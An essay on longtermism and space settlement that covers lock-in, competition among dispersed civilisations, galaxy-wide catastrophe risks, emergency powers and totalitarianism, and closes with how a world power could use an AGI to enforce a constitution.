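On this definition, a feature can be locked in before it exists. For example, if a Pólya urn has a thousand balls, half of them red, the draws continue forever, but the long-run share of red balls will almost certainly be between 45% and 55%.

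In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers the definition by Finnveden and colleagues the best available, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, which excludes the unwilling rulers described earlier. He also rejects defining lock-in as a state that is very likely to persist. Depending on how strictly one defines "the same state", that definition could include trivial cases or exclude a society trapped in an endless cycle of booms and busts. Their definition avoids these problems, but it has no sharp boundary, because "notable" uncertainty and a "much smaller" set are matters of degree. MacAskill concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence.

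### Do the effects wash out?

A common objection is that the effects of anything we do will fade over a long enough time, because history behaves like the urn that returns to 50%. Civilisations have always changed, and almost nothing people did ten thousand years ago seems to have set the course of the present in a way they could have predicted.

Many people who make this objection accept one exception, human extinction. MacAskill replies that extinction is less exceptional than they think. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. If a replacement civilisation would be just as good as ours, preventing extinction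 might be worth about 75% less than it first appears. Anyone who thinks it is worth much more than that has to believe that one civilisation can be lastingly better than another, which is the kind of effect the objection denies.

His other reply is that the causes of past change may disappear. Rulers have died, children have grown up with different values from their parents, and new inventions and foreign rivals have overturned old regimes. Much longer lives, successors designed to share their makers' values, institutions enforced by AI and the end of major technological discovery could remove most of these causes.

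Whether effects wash out depends on how the risk of disruption changes over time. If an arrangement breaks down at a rate h(t), the probability that it survives until time t is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The table shows this for three simple cases. In each, the arrangement has a 1% chance of breaking down in the first century.

| Risk in later centuries | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives 1 billion years |
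|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Falls to 1/2% in the second century, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 95% | 91% | 85% |
| Halves every century | 98% | 98% | 98% |

MacAskill points out that an arrangement has a chance of lasting forever only if its total risk over all time is finite. The total is finite only in the last row. But the middle row shows that an effect can be likely to last a billion years even if it is certain to disappear eventually. The objection is therefore strongest if some constant source of disruption remains, however small.

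Competition could keep the future from being settled early. In a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a reader asks what would happen if several immortal rulers or permanent institutions had conflicting values. If they fought indefinitely, natural selection might continue among them, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on either one dominant power or a lasting balance between several.

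An August 2025 essay for Forethought estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. By coincidence, the first draw from a Pólya urn also reduces the expected variance of the final share by exactly a third, from 1/12 to 1/18. On this estimate, most of the variance in the value of the future depends on what happens after this century.

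The figure is a personal judgement, not a model's output. It also doesn't measure how much people can improve the future, because variance would fall in the same way if the decisive events were beyond anyone's control. The first draw from the urn, for example, matters a great deal, but nobody chooses its colour. MacAskill accepts that, to answer the objection, an effect must both last and predictably change the expected value of the future.

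### The first allocation of star systems

Space settlement could produce a lasting balance of power without a central ruler. The reason is defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. A technology can be extremely destructive and still favour defenders, as nuclear weapons do when they deter a stronger country from invading.

MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be defence-dominant, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to move resources over many light years, and the defender could probably see them coming. The attacker's information about where to aim would be years old, and the defender could keep moving its resources at random. A cloud of dust around the system would make a fast approach dangerous. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a gram of dust would release about as much energy as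 130,000 tonnes of TNT. The defender could also threaten to destroy everything worth taking, although this would not deter an attacker who only wanted a rival gone.

On Earth, defence dominance has never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody invented a way to overcome them. But if defenders still have the advantage when there is nothing important left to invent, they may keep it indefinitely. The first allocation of star systems could then last as long as the stars do. Owners might sell or give away some systems, but what they had to trade would still depend on that allocation.

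**The rule for making the first allocation would therefore matter enormously.** MacAskill considers three possibilities.

Under a first-come rule, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins can keep their advantage. Even a tiny lead could be decisive. If two groups launch equally fast probes from the same place, and both have enough of them, the group that launches a week earlier reaches every system first. A later group can win only with faster probes, which can claim almost everything beyond the point where they overtake the rival's. The advantage of going first is therefore greatest once nobody can build a much faster probe.

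An auction would favour whoever is richest when it is held. Suppose a group has 5% of the world's wealth, its wealth grows 3% a year faster than everyone else's, and groups buy systems in proportion to their wealth. The group would get 5% of the systems if the auction were held today, but about half if it were held a century from now. The auction's date would have permanent effects, although it might depend on little more than when negotiators reached a deal.

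A planned allocation could avoid rewarding strength or wealth, for example by giving every living person an equal share. But any mistake in the plan would be just as permanent. The planners would have to decide who counts as a person, whether future generations get a share, and what to do about people who sell their shares cheaply before they understand their value. They would also need enough power to stop others from ignoring the plan, at least until the rightful owners had arrived and could defend themselves.

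A decentralised expansion can therefore lock in the advantage of whoever was strong at the start. A galaxy with a million independent societies might look open and varied even if all of them descended from one company that launched its probes before anyone else was ready. That company's early lead could shape the galaxy permanently without anyone ruling it.

Defence dominance wouldn't fix every later outcome, because it protects territory but doesn't stop beliefs from changing. MacAskill notes that ideas could still spread between societies that can't conquer one another, and that the owners of star systems could change their minds about what to do with them. For the asymmetry argument, this means defence dominance makes it much harder to unite a dispersed civilisation by force, but its members might still agree to unite.

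## What a dispersed future becomes when no one can steer it

The asymmetry argument depends on how a future that nobody controls is likely to turn out, because if a dispersed civilisation would do well anyway, it would hardly matter that nobody could reunite it. Critics of early expansion expect trouble because competition might gradually eliminate whatever makes a future worth having, a race for territory might use up much of what the competitors are racing for, and one of billions of independent settlements might eventually destroy the rest.

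### Selection among societies

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that we can't trust evolution to go on producing good things just because it has produced brains, language and science. He calls that trust Panglossian, after Voltaire's incurable optimist. He points out that our past may have been lucky. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any observers would still live on one of the others and see an unbroken record of success. Even if past progress was inevitable, the conditions that favoured it could end.

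He illustrates this with two scenarios involving uploads, which are digital copies of human minds that can duplicate themselves.

In one scenario, uploads start paying specialised software to do things they used to do themselves, such as arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives. Uploads who keep doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient competitors, until no complete minds remain, only networks of modules. If nothing in these networks is conscious, the society could be rich and technologically advanced but have no one in it to benefit.

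In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves them no time for humour, love, games or art. They spend their lives on repetitive work that slightly improves some measure of output.

People today have plenty of leisure. Bostrom thinks competition hasn't removed it because our behaviour hasn't caught up with modern conditions. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men want that. Human reproduction is also slow, whereas a population of uploads could double within days. Even a civilisation that settled space in every direction at the speed of light couldn't increase its resources that fast for long. Without limits on copying, income per mind would fall to subsistence level, and minds that spent anything on leisure would leave fewer copies.

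Art and play might survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to grow and carry it, and human displays may work similarly. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much of value. Uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could certify their abilities with fewer resources. Some extravagant displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which competing Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

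Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which minds that value things besides efficiency could lose this competition. They could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps without falling in number, while others took nearly everything else. Suppose societies with leisure own 99% of all resources and grow by 2% a year, while single-minded competitors own 1% and grow by 3%. After about 940 years the shares will have reversed, even though the leisured societies will have grown richer throughout. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

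A society that foresaw this could try to prevent such competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes would stop random changes in copied minds, but minds also change when they learn, enhance themselves or combine with others. Preventing all of that might require what Bostrom calls a "fossilized world", without experiments or social change. The competitors may also already exist, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves if they could.

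Bostrom therefore prefers to change what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete, conscious minds. He doubts that a free market would protect these minds well enough, because powerful competitors might rob them or rewrite the laws, and the minds' own values might drift. Their survival is also a public good, which most people would leave to others to pay for.

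However, a society that taxes its most productive members grows more slowly than neighbours that don't. Selection then resumes between societies, and the society with the tax either becomes marginal or abandons it, perhaps in advance if it expects to lose. A singleton has no outside competitors, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. He doesn't conclude that people should start building one, because nobody knows whether his scenarios would happen by default, and a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

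Bostrom's conclusion depends on what faster-growing neighbours can do with their growth. If star systems are defence-dominant, a society that already owns one can keep taxing itself and writing poetry, however rich its neighbours become. Those neighbours can still beat it to unclaimed systems until none are left. Defence dominance therefore makes the society much less likely to go extinct, but does little to stop its share of the territory from shrinking.

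### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, treats Bostrom's scenarios as examples of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical model is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, and people had no way to hold a global vote on whether farming should spread.

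Modern life seems less constrained by competition. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might make them more competitive. Assadi gives two reasons not to expect this freedom to last. Technology currently changes too fast for selection to spread the most competitive practices before conditions change again, but progress may eventually slow. Incomes are also far above subsistence, but population growth could catch up once economic growth reaches physical limits.

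Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that each society can ignore its competitors. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, it is at least as likely as the chance that none of them occurs. Someone who gives each a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it haven't occurred, must accept at least a 6.4% chance of an evolutionary future. To get below 1%, they would have to give each a chance of almost 80%.

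Only the defensive advantage is clearly compatible with a decentralised future. A world government is a central authority, and powers that coordinated closely enough to stop every unwanted practice would form a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. Farming left many early farmers worse off, but their descendants built civilisation. The definition also compares the outcome with what the dominant actors of the time would have chosen, and they might have chosen badly.

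In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values have a built-in disadvantage and tries to isolate the hardest version of the problem (*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*). He argues that even if people had learned to build AI systems that do what their makers intend, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake.

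How much a group's values would lose in competition with the locusts depends on when the group has to act on them. A group that wants to fill its galaxies with happy people can expand almost as fast as the locusts and build its cities later. If carrying the instructions for those cities slowed its probes by one part in a billion, they would be a year behind after a billion light years, as if they had launched a year late. The handicap is much larger for values that restrict how a group expands, such as a refusal to use suffering minds as workers.

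The patient strategy also requires the group to keep its original goals through a very long race. One commenter on Carlsmith's argument estimates that leaving locusts completely unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The commenter thinks serious countermeasures would be necessary if space combat did not favour defenders strongly enough.

### A race for unclaimed stars

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) works out mathematically what such a race would reward. In his model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars. Each seed that arrives grows a colony, which launches more seeds. The first seed to reach an oasis owns it, because nobody can enforce property rights in places that nobody has reached. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists begin with varied values and enough independence to act on them, and that the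 expansion lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

The number of new colonies that each frontier colony founds is

G = R/(C × A),

where R is what the colony has to spend when it launches, C is the cost of a seed and A is the number of seeds it must send for one to survive the journey. The colonists choose how long to grow, how far to send the seeds, and how fast and how tough to make them. The winning strategy has the highest average speed, counting the time spent at oases as well as in flight, while keeping G at or above 1, since otherwise the lineage dies out.

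Hanson shows that G at the frontier ends up at exactly 1, meaning that on average only one of a colony's seeds succeeds, however many it launches. If each colony founded two others, a rival group could launch earlier or fly farther, lose more seeds on the way, found only one colony each time, and still pull ahead. Competition continues until no group has any growth left to trade for speed.

Colonists at the frontier therefore have reason to devote enormous resources to helping seeds survive the flight. If seeds face a constant risk per light year, halving that risk reduces the number needed for one to arrive from A to the square root of A. If that number was a trillion, it falls to a million, and halving the risk again reduces it to a thousand. Colonists would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources per seed to achieve the first halving.

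Those who fall behind usually keep their ancestors' priorities. They hurry to catch up instead of settling down, and ignore anything that yields resources too slowly, which could include most starlight and the bulk of the stars. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He thought such a wave could already have passed through our region, because it would leave a few untouched systems like ours among much unused matter.

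This waste differs from the loss Bostrom describes because the racers would gain by agreeing to slow down. Some of the waste comes from the physics of high speeds. The table shows the kinetic energy of a probe of fixed mass, not counting the fuel it needs for braking.

| Probe speed | Years to travel 100 light years | Energy compared with 0.9c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 111.1 | 1 |
| 0.99c | 101.0 | 4.7 |
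| 0.999c | 100.1 | 16.5 |
| 0.9999c | 100.01 | 54 |

The last step more than triples the energy needed and saves about a month. That would be absurd for a civilisation travelling alone, but it might secure an entire star system for a group whose rival would otherwise arrive a week earlier.

A standard economic model of contests gives a rough idea of the possible waste. Suppose n equally strong groups compete for a prize, and each wins a share equal to its share of the total spending. If each spends whatever is best for itself, together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, which is half for two groups and 90% for ten.

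These figures are based on the assumption that using more resources always wins a larger share, which may be false. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only a few hours of one star's output to send probes to every reachable galaxy. If more energy or more probes soon stopped giving anyone an advantage, a race might consume only a small part of what the competitors won.

Their plan also challenges Hanson's assumption in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that there will be many generations of colonists. He assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light years in one voyage, so colonists have to stop often and selection acts at every stop. If two or three stages were enough to settle everything, selection would have little time to work, and the result would depend mainly on the values of whoever launched first.

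Hanson is also less gloomy about life behind the frontier than the wildfire comparison suggests. If colonies occasionally left behind a few people who gave up the race, they could develop the local oases and repopulate abandoned ones nearby. Since even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders, they might hold the region indefinitely. Leaving them behind would barely slow the frontier, so selection against colonies that did this would be weak. Most of the settled volume lies far behind the frontier, and it could fill with societies whose character did not depend on the race.

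He thinks the colonists might still find nobility and happiness in their hard lives at the frontier. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

His account also suggests that central control would lapse once growth and innovation slow down. While the home system is growing quickly, later and more advanced missions can overtake colonists who break the rules. After the slowdown, a group with a head start can stay ahead. In the 1998 model, colonists who care most about the race don't leave in earnest until growth at home has started to slow, so they would be setting out at about the time the centre was losing its ability to punish them.

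### One settlement that destroys the rest

Competition does its damage gradually, whereas Jordan Stone's June 2025 post, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, is about sudden disasters that would spread across a whole galaxy. Settling other planets protects a civilisation from asteroids and volcanoes, and settling distant stars protects it from exploding stars. Neither protects it from a disaster that keeps spreading after one settlement starts it.

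The clearest example is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a small region that changed to a more stable state would expand at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Another example is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

Stone gives personal estimates of the chance that each danger is physically possible and, if so, that it would end a galactic civilisation. Lukas Finnveden, one of the researchers behind the definition of lock-in, replied to the list item by item.

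| Danger | Possible? | Would end a galactic civilisation? | Finnveden's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Doubtful, because an advanced civilisation could watch for them and destroy them |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | No firm view |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | The 50% is for whether it can happen at all, not whether anyone could cause it |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | No firm view |
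| Time travel | 10% | 50% | The 50% seems high |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | No firm view |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% | No firm view |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | Worrying, but would not spread everywhere from one place |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Depends on attackers having the advantage, but defenders probably have it |
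| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | As for superintelligence |

If the estimates are independent, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of these dangers is real and powerful enough. But that figure depends heavily on a few rows. If we accept Finnveden's objections to self-replicating machines, superintelligence, aliens and social collapse, and drop all four, the chance falls to 71%. Stone also says that a conservative estimate for the speculative physics would be closer to 1% than 10%. If we assign 1% to every remaining danger except vacuum decay, the chance falls to 52%, almost all from vacuum decay.

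Finnveden notes that the survey behind the 50% figure gave a much lower chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay. Stone replies that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. This is too strong, as Finnveden shows with the example of a 10¹⁰⁰-kilogram black hole, whose behaviour we can calculate but which nobody could build because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Stone also expects that more than half of such dangers are still undiscovered, which is a reason not to treat the list as complete.

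#### Why the number of settlements matters

If somebody can cause such a disaster, the formula for the chance of at least one failure in a fleet of probes also applies to settlements. Suppose each of 100 billion star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one is about 10% in the first century and over 99.99% within 10,000 years. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering elsewhere in the galaxy, though an accident would have the same effect.

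In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. He thinks humanity might not find it very hard to reduce its risk to 1% per century. But to keep the whole galaxy's risk at that level, each system would have to reduce its own to 0.00000000001%, and he is less sure that this is possible.

Ord also gives a simple model in which settlements both protect and endanger one another. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle the lost planets unless all of them fail in the same century. With n planets, the risk to the whole civilisation is roughly

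0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000.

The risk is about 10% per century with one planet and about 1% with two. It falls to its lowest point, about seven in a million, at six planets and then rises, reaching 63% with a million planets (the simple sum no longer works for numbers this large). Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, but in any model of this kind, adding backups soon stops helping much while the danger keeps growing.

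Ord's point applies to centralised civilisations too. Even if every settlement obeyed the same law and wished the others well, a dangerous accident could still happen in any of them. Central control would help only if the authority could keep most settlements from having the means to cause a disaster.

#### Replies

Another commenter questions whether the risks are independent. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, 100 billion settlements are as safe from it as one. If there is a 50% chance that it is impossible, the risk from it is at most 50%, however many settlements there are and however long they last. A long history without disaster would also be some evidence that the danger isn't real. Stone answers that a galactic civilisation could hardly distinguish perfect safety from a tiny risk that would eventually lead to disaster. That is true, but it doesn't show that the risk exists. Stone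 later explained that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.

Finnveden also expects people to find a solution if expansion would otherwise be predictably disastrous. He thinks interstellar settlement is slow and difficult enough that very capable AI will probably arrive first and, if it shares our aims, leave plenty of time to find one. Stone's own proposals fall between central control and free expansion.

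A further reply is that settlements moving apart will eventually be out of reach of each other's disasters. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so nothing could spread from one to the other. Another reader pointed out that, under special relativity, two such probes that each leave home at 0.7c move apart at about 0.94c, so a disaster travelling at the speed of light can still cross the gap.

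The expansion of the universe does eventually separate them, but the readers estimated that this would take about 20 billion years for those two probes. Until then, a disaster that began near home would leave only survivors fleeing outwards in a thin shell around the edge.

For a fast expansion between galaxies, the protection is better than this suggests. By Olson's calculation, signals from up to seven eighths of the final volume can never reach home. The distance that prevents home from correcting colonies there also protects it from any disaster that begins there, since nothing travels faster than a signal. Many regions would be similarly safe from one another, so no single colony could destroy everyone.

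Settlements within the Milky Way get no such protection, because gravity holds our group of galaxies together. On Stone's argument, the most dangerous kind of expansion is therefore one that fills a single galaxy with independent, technologically powerful societies. The first commenter noted that waiting is less clearly safer once people can build fast intergalactic probes. Stone also accepts that if alien civilisations exist and have spread independently, one of them may start the disaster whether or not we stay at home.

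### War, defence and moral agreement

The philosopher Émile P. Torres is more worried about deliberate war. Torres argues in *Nautilus* that settling the universe could raise rather than lower the chance of human annihilation. The argument draws on evolutionary biology, in which isolated populations grow apart, and on theories of international relations, in which societies with no authority above them have reason to fear one another. Torres had already made this argument in the journal *Futures*, in a paper inspired by Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*. As Stone recalls it, Deudney puts the point of no return as early as a self-sustaining colony on Mars, because the colony would diverge culturally and Earth could no longer control it.

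*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion about colonisation that "the longer the delay, the better". This implies that there is never a right time to expand, so it is much stronger than the asymmetry argument, which supports waiting in order to decide better.

Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that anyone planning expansion should take the risk of vast suffering seriously. But he considers Torres's "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed, and fears that people will take it too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, approaches the choice through the expected value of the future. That value depends partly on who will live in that future and whether their lives will be worth living, so peace alone would not settle the choice.

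Much of the disagreement about war is over defence dominance, or whether defenders have the advantage over attackers. If attackers can't gain from conquest, societies that distrust one another have less reason to strike first. Stone thinks attackers will win in the end because destruction has always been easier than protection, while Finnveden puts the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50%. Both could be partly right. Hanson suggests that conquering an oasis would take too many resources, but that destroying one from a distance might be feasible. Societies would then have little reason to attack for gain, but could still have good reason to attack out of fear.

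Perfect defences would also protect bad settlements. In another comment on Stone's post, Aviel Parrack imagines a coalition that sends ships to stop a society from torturing its inhabitants but can do nothing. The worst society can destroy the others if attackers have the advantage, or go on harming its own people for as long as its star lasts if defenders do. Parrack concludes that either case may call for strong governance in space, unless good societies tend to win for some other reason.

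If independent societies converge on similar moral views, they would end up doing roughly what a wise central authority would have chosen, so irreversibility would matter much less. Assadi considers two ways this convergence could happen. If there are moral facts, careful thinkers everywhere might discover them, as they discover the same mathematics. If there aren't, people with similar psychology might still come to want similar things after enough reflection.

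However, if 99% of 100 billion settlements converged on good values, most of the galaxy would go well, but any one of the remaining billion could still start a disaster of the kind Stone describes. Convergence also needs societies that have time to reflect and are willing to act on their conclusions. Hanson's frontier selects against people who stop to reflect, though less so if they wait until after the race to do it.

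### The case for dispersal

Dispersal also has advantages that would be hard to copy under a central order. One is that no single mistake affects everyone. Suppose people choose the basic rules of society badly half the time. Under one authority, there is a 50% chance that the whole civilisation lives under bad rules. With a thousand independent societies, roughly half will almost certainly do well.

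The two arrangements are equally good on average, so dispersal is better only if there is a further reason not to let everything depend on one choice. For example, people might reasonably care more about guaranteeing that some good societies exist than about doubling their number. They might also expect societies to learn from one another.

Societies gain a lot if they can learn from one another. Suppose each has a 10% chance of discovering a much better way to live. A single society will probably miss it, but among ten there is a 65% chance that at least one finds it, and the others can then adopt it. The same formula gave the chance of at least one failure, but here having more societies helps. A good idea can spread without conquest, and a radio message can carry it at the speed of light.

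The effect of having many settlements therefore depends on whether the best, the worst or the typical one matters most. A single settlement is enough to make a useful discovery or cause a galaxy-wide disaster. But the everyday quality of life across the galaxy depends on what most settlements are like, and selection would make most of them worse.

Variety can also protect a civilisation directly. Stone lists "weakness by homogeneity" among the possible causes of collapse, because a society built on the same pattern everywhere might fall to a single computer virus or hostile machine. Another commenter suggests preventing disasters by making star systems behave much more alike, but worries that this would limit liberty and different ways of flourishing. Similar societies could also share a moral blind spot, leaving nobody to point it out.

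A civilisation could get many of these benefits without interstellar settlement. In Ord's model, six planets provide nearly all the useful backups. Thousands of varied habitats around the Sun could also exchange ideas within hours, whereas a message between opposite sides of the galaxy would take up to 100,000 years. But one government could reach all the habitats if they were that close together. If the main danger is a central authority that goes bad, distance may be the best protection against it, even though distance also hinders recall.

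## Whether a central order would ever let go

The asymmetry argument assumes that a centralised civilisation can later disperse. A rich civilisation with good spacecraft could send people to other stars, but it would still be centralised if every settlement obeyed the same authority. For the future to be decentralised, that authority would also have to give up its power to overrule the settlements. It probably could, but it might not be willing to.

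The asymmetry argument gives the authority a reason not to let go. If nobody can reunite a dispersed civilisation, letting go will be just as irreversible in a thousand years as it is today, and there will probably still be more to learn. A cautious government could therefore accept the case for waiting every time the question came up, and never let go. In theory, waiting stops being worthwhile once the harm done by further delay outweighs the value of the remaining lessons, but the people who decide whether that time has come would lose power by admitting that it has.

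### Emergency powers

An authority that held back expansion while people reflected would resemble a government with emergency powers, which are meant to free it from some of its usual limits only until a danger has passed. Such powers often last much longer than the danger. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency after President Anwar Sadat was assassinated in 1981, and it lasted until 2012. Syria's lasted from 1963 to 2011.

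In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year and a 7% chance in an emergency year, its chance of eroding within ten years would be 34% without an emergency and 52% if the emergency lasted all ten years.

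This doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the damage. Governments declare emergencies during wars and unrest, which can themselves weaken a democracy, and leaders who already want more power have a reason to declare one. But the second explanation is hardly more reassuring for a civilisation choosing whom to trust with a delay, since leaders who want more power would also want to run the delay.

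The outcome also depends on who can resist. Turkey's government declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, and Lührmann and Rooney note that international observers no longer consider the country democratic. They contrast this with the United States, where President Trump's emergency declaration met resistance. They took that resistance as a sign of a much more robust democracy, but thought the declaration still carried real risks.

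Governments can also break promises of local self-government. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018–2019 to effectively revoke the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. A federation that promised its future colonies independence might break its promise in a similar way.

According to Wikipedia's *Democratic backsliding*, more than half of all episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a country became more autocratic were soon followed by a return towards democracy. This is good evidence that concentrated power is often temporary on Earth. But an authority that delays expansion would have an unusually durable excuse for staying in power, because the danger of an unauthorised launch, unlike a coup or a flood, lasts for as long as anyone can build a probe.

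### Central powers that withdrew

Some central powers have given up enormous territories. In 1945 about 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived under colonial rule. Most of them had independent governments twenty years later.

The colonial powers seldom gave up their colonies voluntarily. Britain left India in 1947, when it was deeply in debt after the Second World War. The Netherlands fought to keep Indonesia and gave it up in 1949, partly because the United States threatened to withhold aid. France fought in Algeria for almost eight years. Portugal fought in three African colonies until its army officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974. The colonial powers had creditors, allies and rivals they couldn't ignore, and the independence movements could get weapons and diplomatic support from abroad. A government that ruled everyone would face no such outside pressure, because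 there would be no foreign countries to lend it money or support its opponents.

The Soviet Union is a better example of a central power that could have used much more force than it did. Its constitution had given each republic the right to secede since the 1920s, but for most of that time the leadership would have crushed any republic that tried. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Lithuania, which had declared independence. The leadership did not follow this with a full-scale war, and by the end of the year all fifteen republics were independent. The leaders had become less willing to use force, while the written right to secede had hardly changed in seventy years.

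Democracies don't always let people leave either. Britain's government agreed to a 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, but the United States fought a civil war in the 1860s rather than let eleven states secede. Those states wanted to protect slavery, so a central government can have good reasons to refuse. A future authority might refuse to release a colony that planned to torture its inhabitants. But it could also use the risk of torture as an excuse to hold on to colonies that had no such plans.

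### Why totalitarian regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined whether the worst kind of central order could last. Totalitarian regimes try to control nearly every part of life to remake human nature. The main ones of the twentieth century did not last long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

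Caplan thinks past totalitarian regimes ended largely because of luck. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war that Hitler need not have started. Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threats and ruled until they died. Caplan points out that communist rule was most secure when it was starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. This counts against the view that communist systems ended because they were unworkable.

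In Caplan's account, these regimes changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms in the 1980s then got out of control. Caplan argues that the Soviet leadership could have avoided the collapse by considering only hard-liners as leader. In China, Deng Xiaoping turned towards the market soon after Mao's death.

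The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see other countries. People in freer societies were obviously richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A regime needs loyal successors to survive, but it can keep up with the outside world only by exposing them to it.

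A world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help the regime stay in power, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten it. This matters for the asymmetry argument because a permanent central order that stopped developing interstellar travel technology might lose the ability to disperse as well as the will.

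The historical evidence for this theory is thin. Caplan accepts that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they effectively count as one case. His claim that the Soviet system was workable is hard to separate from the comparison with the West, since a stagnant economy looks worse next to a growing one. A reader commenting on Caplan's Econlib summary of the chapter (2005) suggested ancient Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years without outside pressure. But Egypt had foreign conquerors and long periods of division, so it is weak evidence for uninterrupted rule.

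Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. These numbers are hard to reconcile with his prediction that a world government is likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means a chance of more than half, the 25% figure implies an overall risk of more than 12.5%. An overall risk of 5% is possible only if the chance of a single world government is at most one in five.

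In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower than Caplan does. Caplan himself isn't very alarmed, and wrote for Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He thinks lasting totalitarian rule would be far more likely under one unified government than in a world of many countries, even if that government began as a democracy, and this comparison is probably the most useful part of his estimate.

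### Removing the causes of change

MacAskill's Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence explains how death, foreign competition and other past causes of change could disappear. If they did, history would be a poor guide to a future central order.

The most detailed proposal comes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose definition of lock-in appeared earlier. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) MacAskill explains how a dominant world power could use such an AI to preserve a constitution:

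1. The rulers train an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. They give it enough power to do so. It might run the government itself, or every military and police robot might follow the constitution and consult the AI in unclear cases. The robots would also look for anyone trying to build disloyal ones.
3. They store copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
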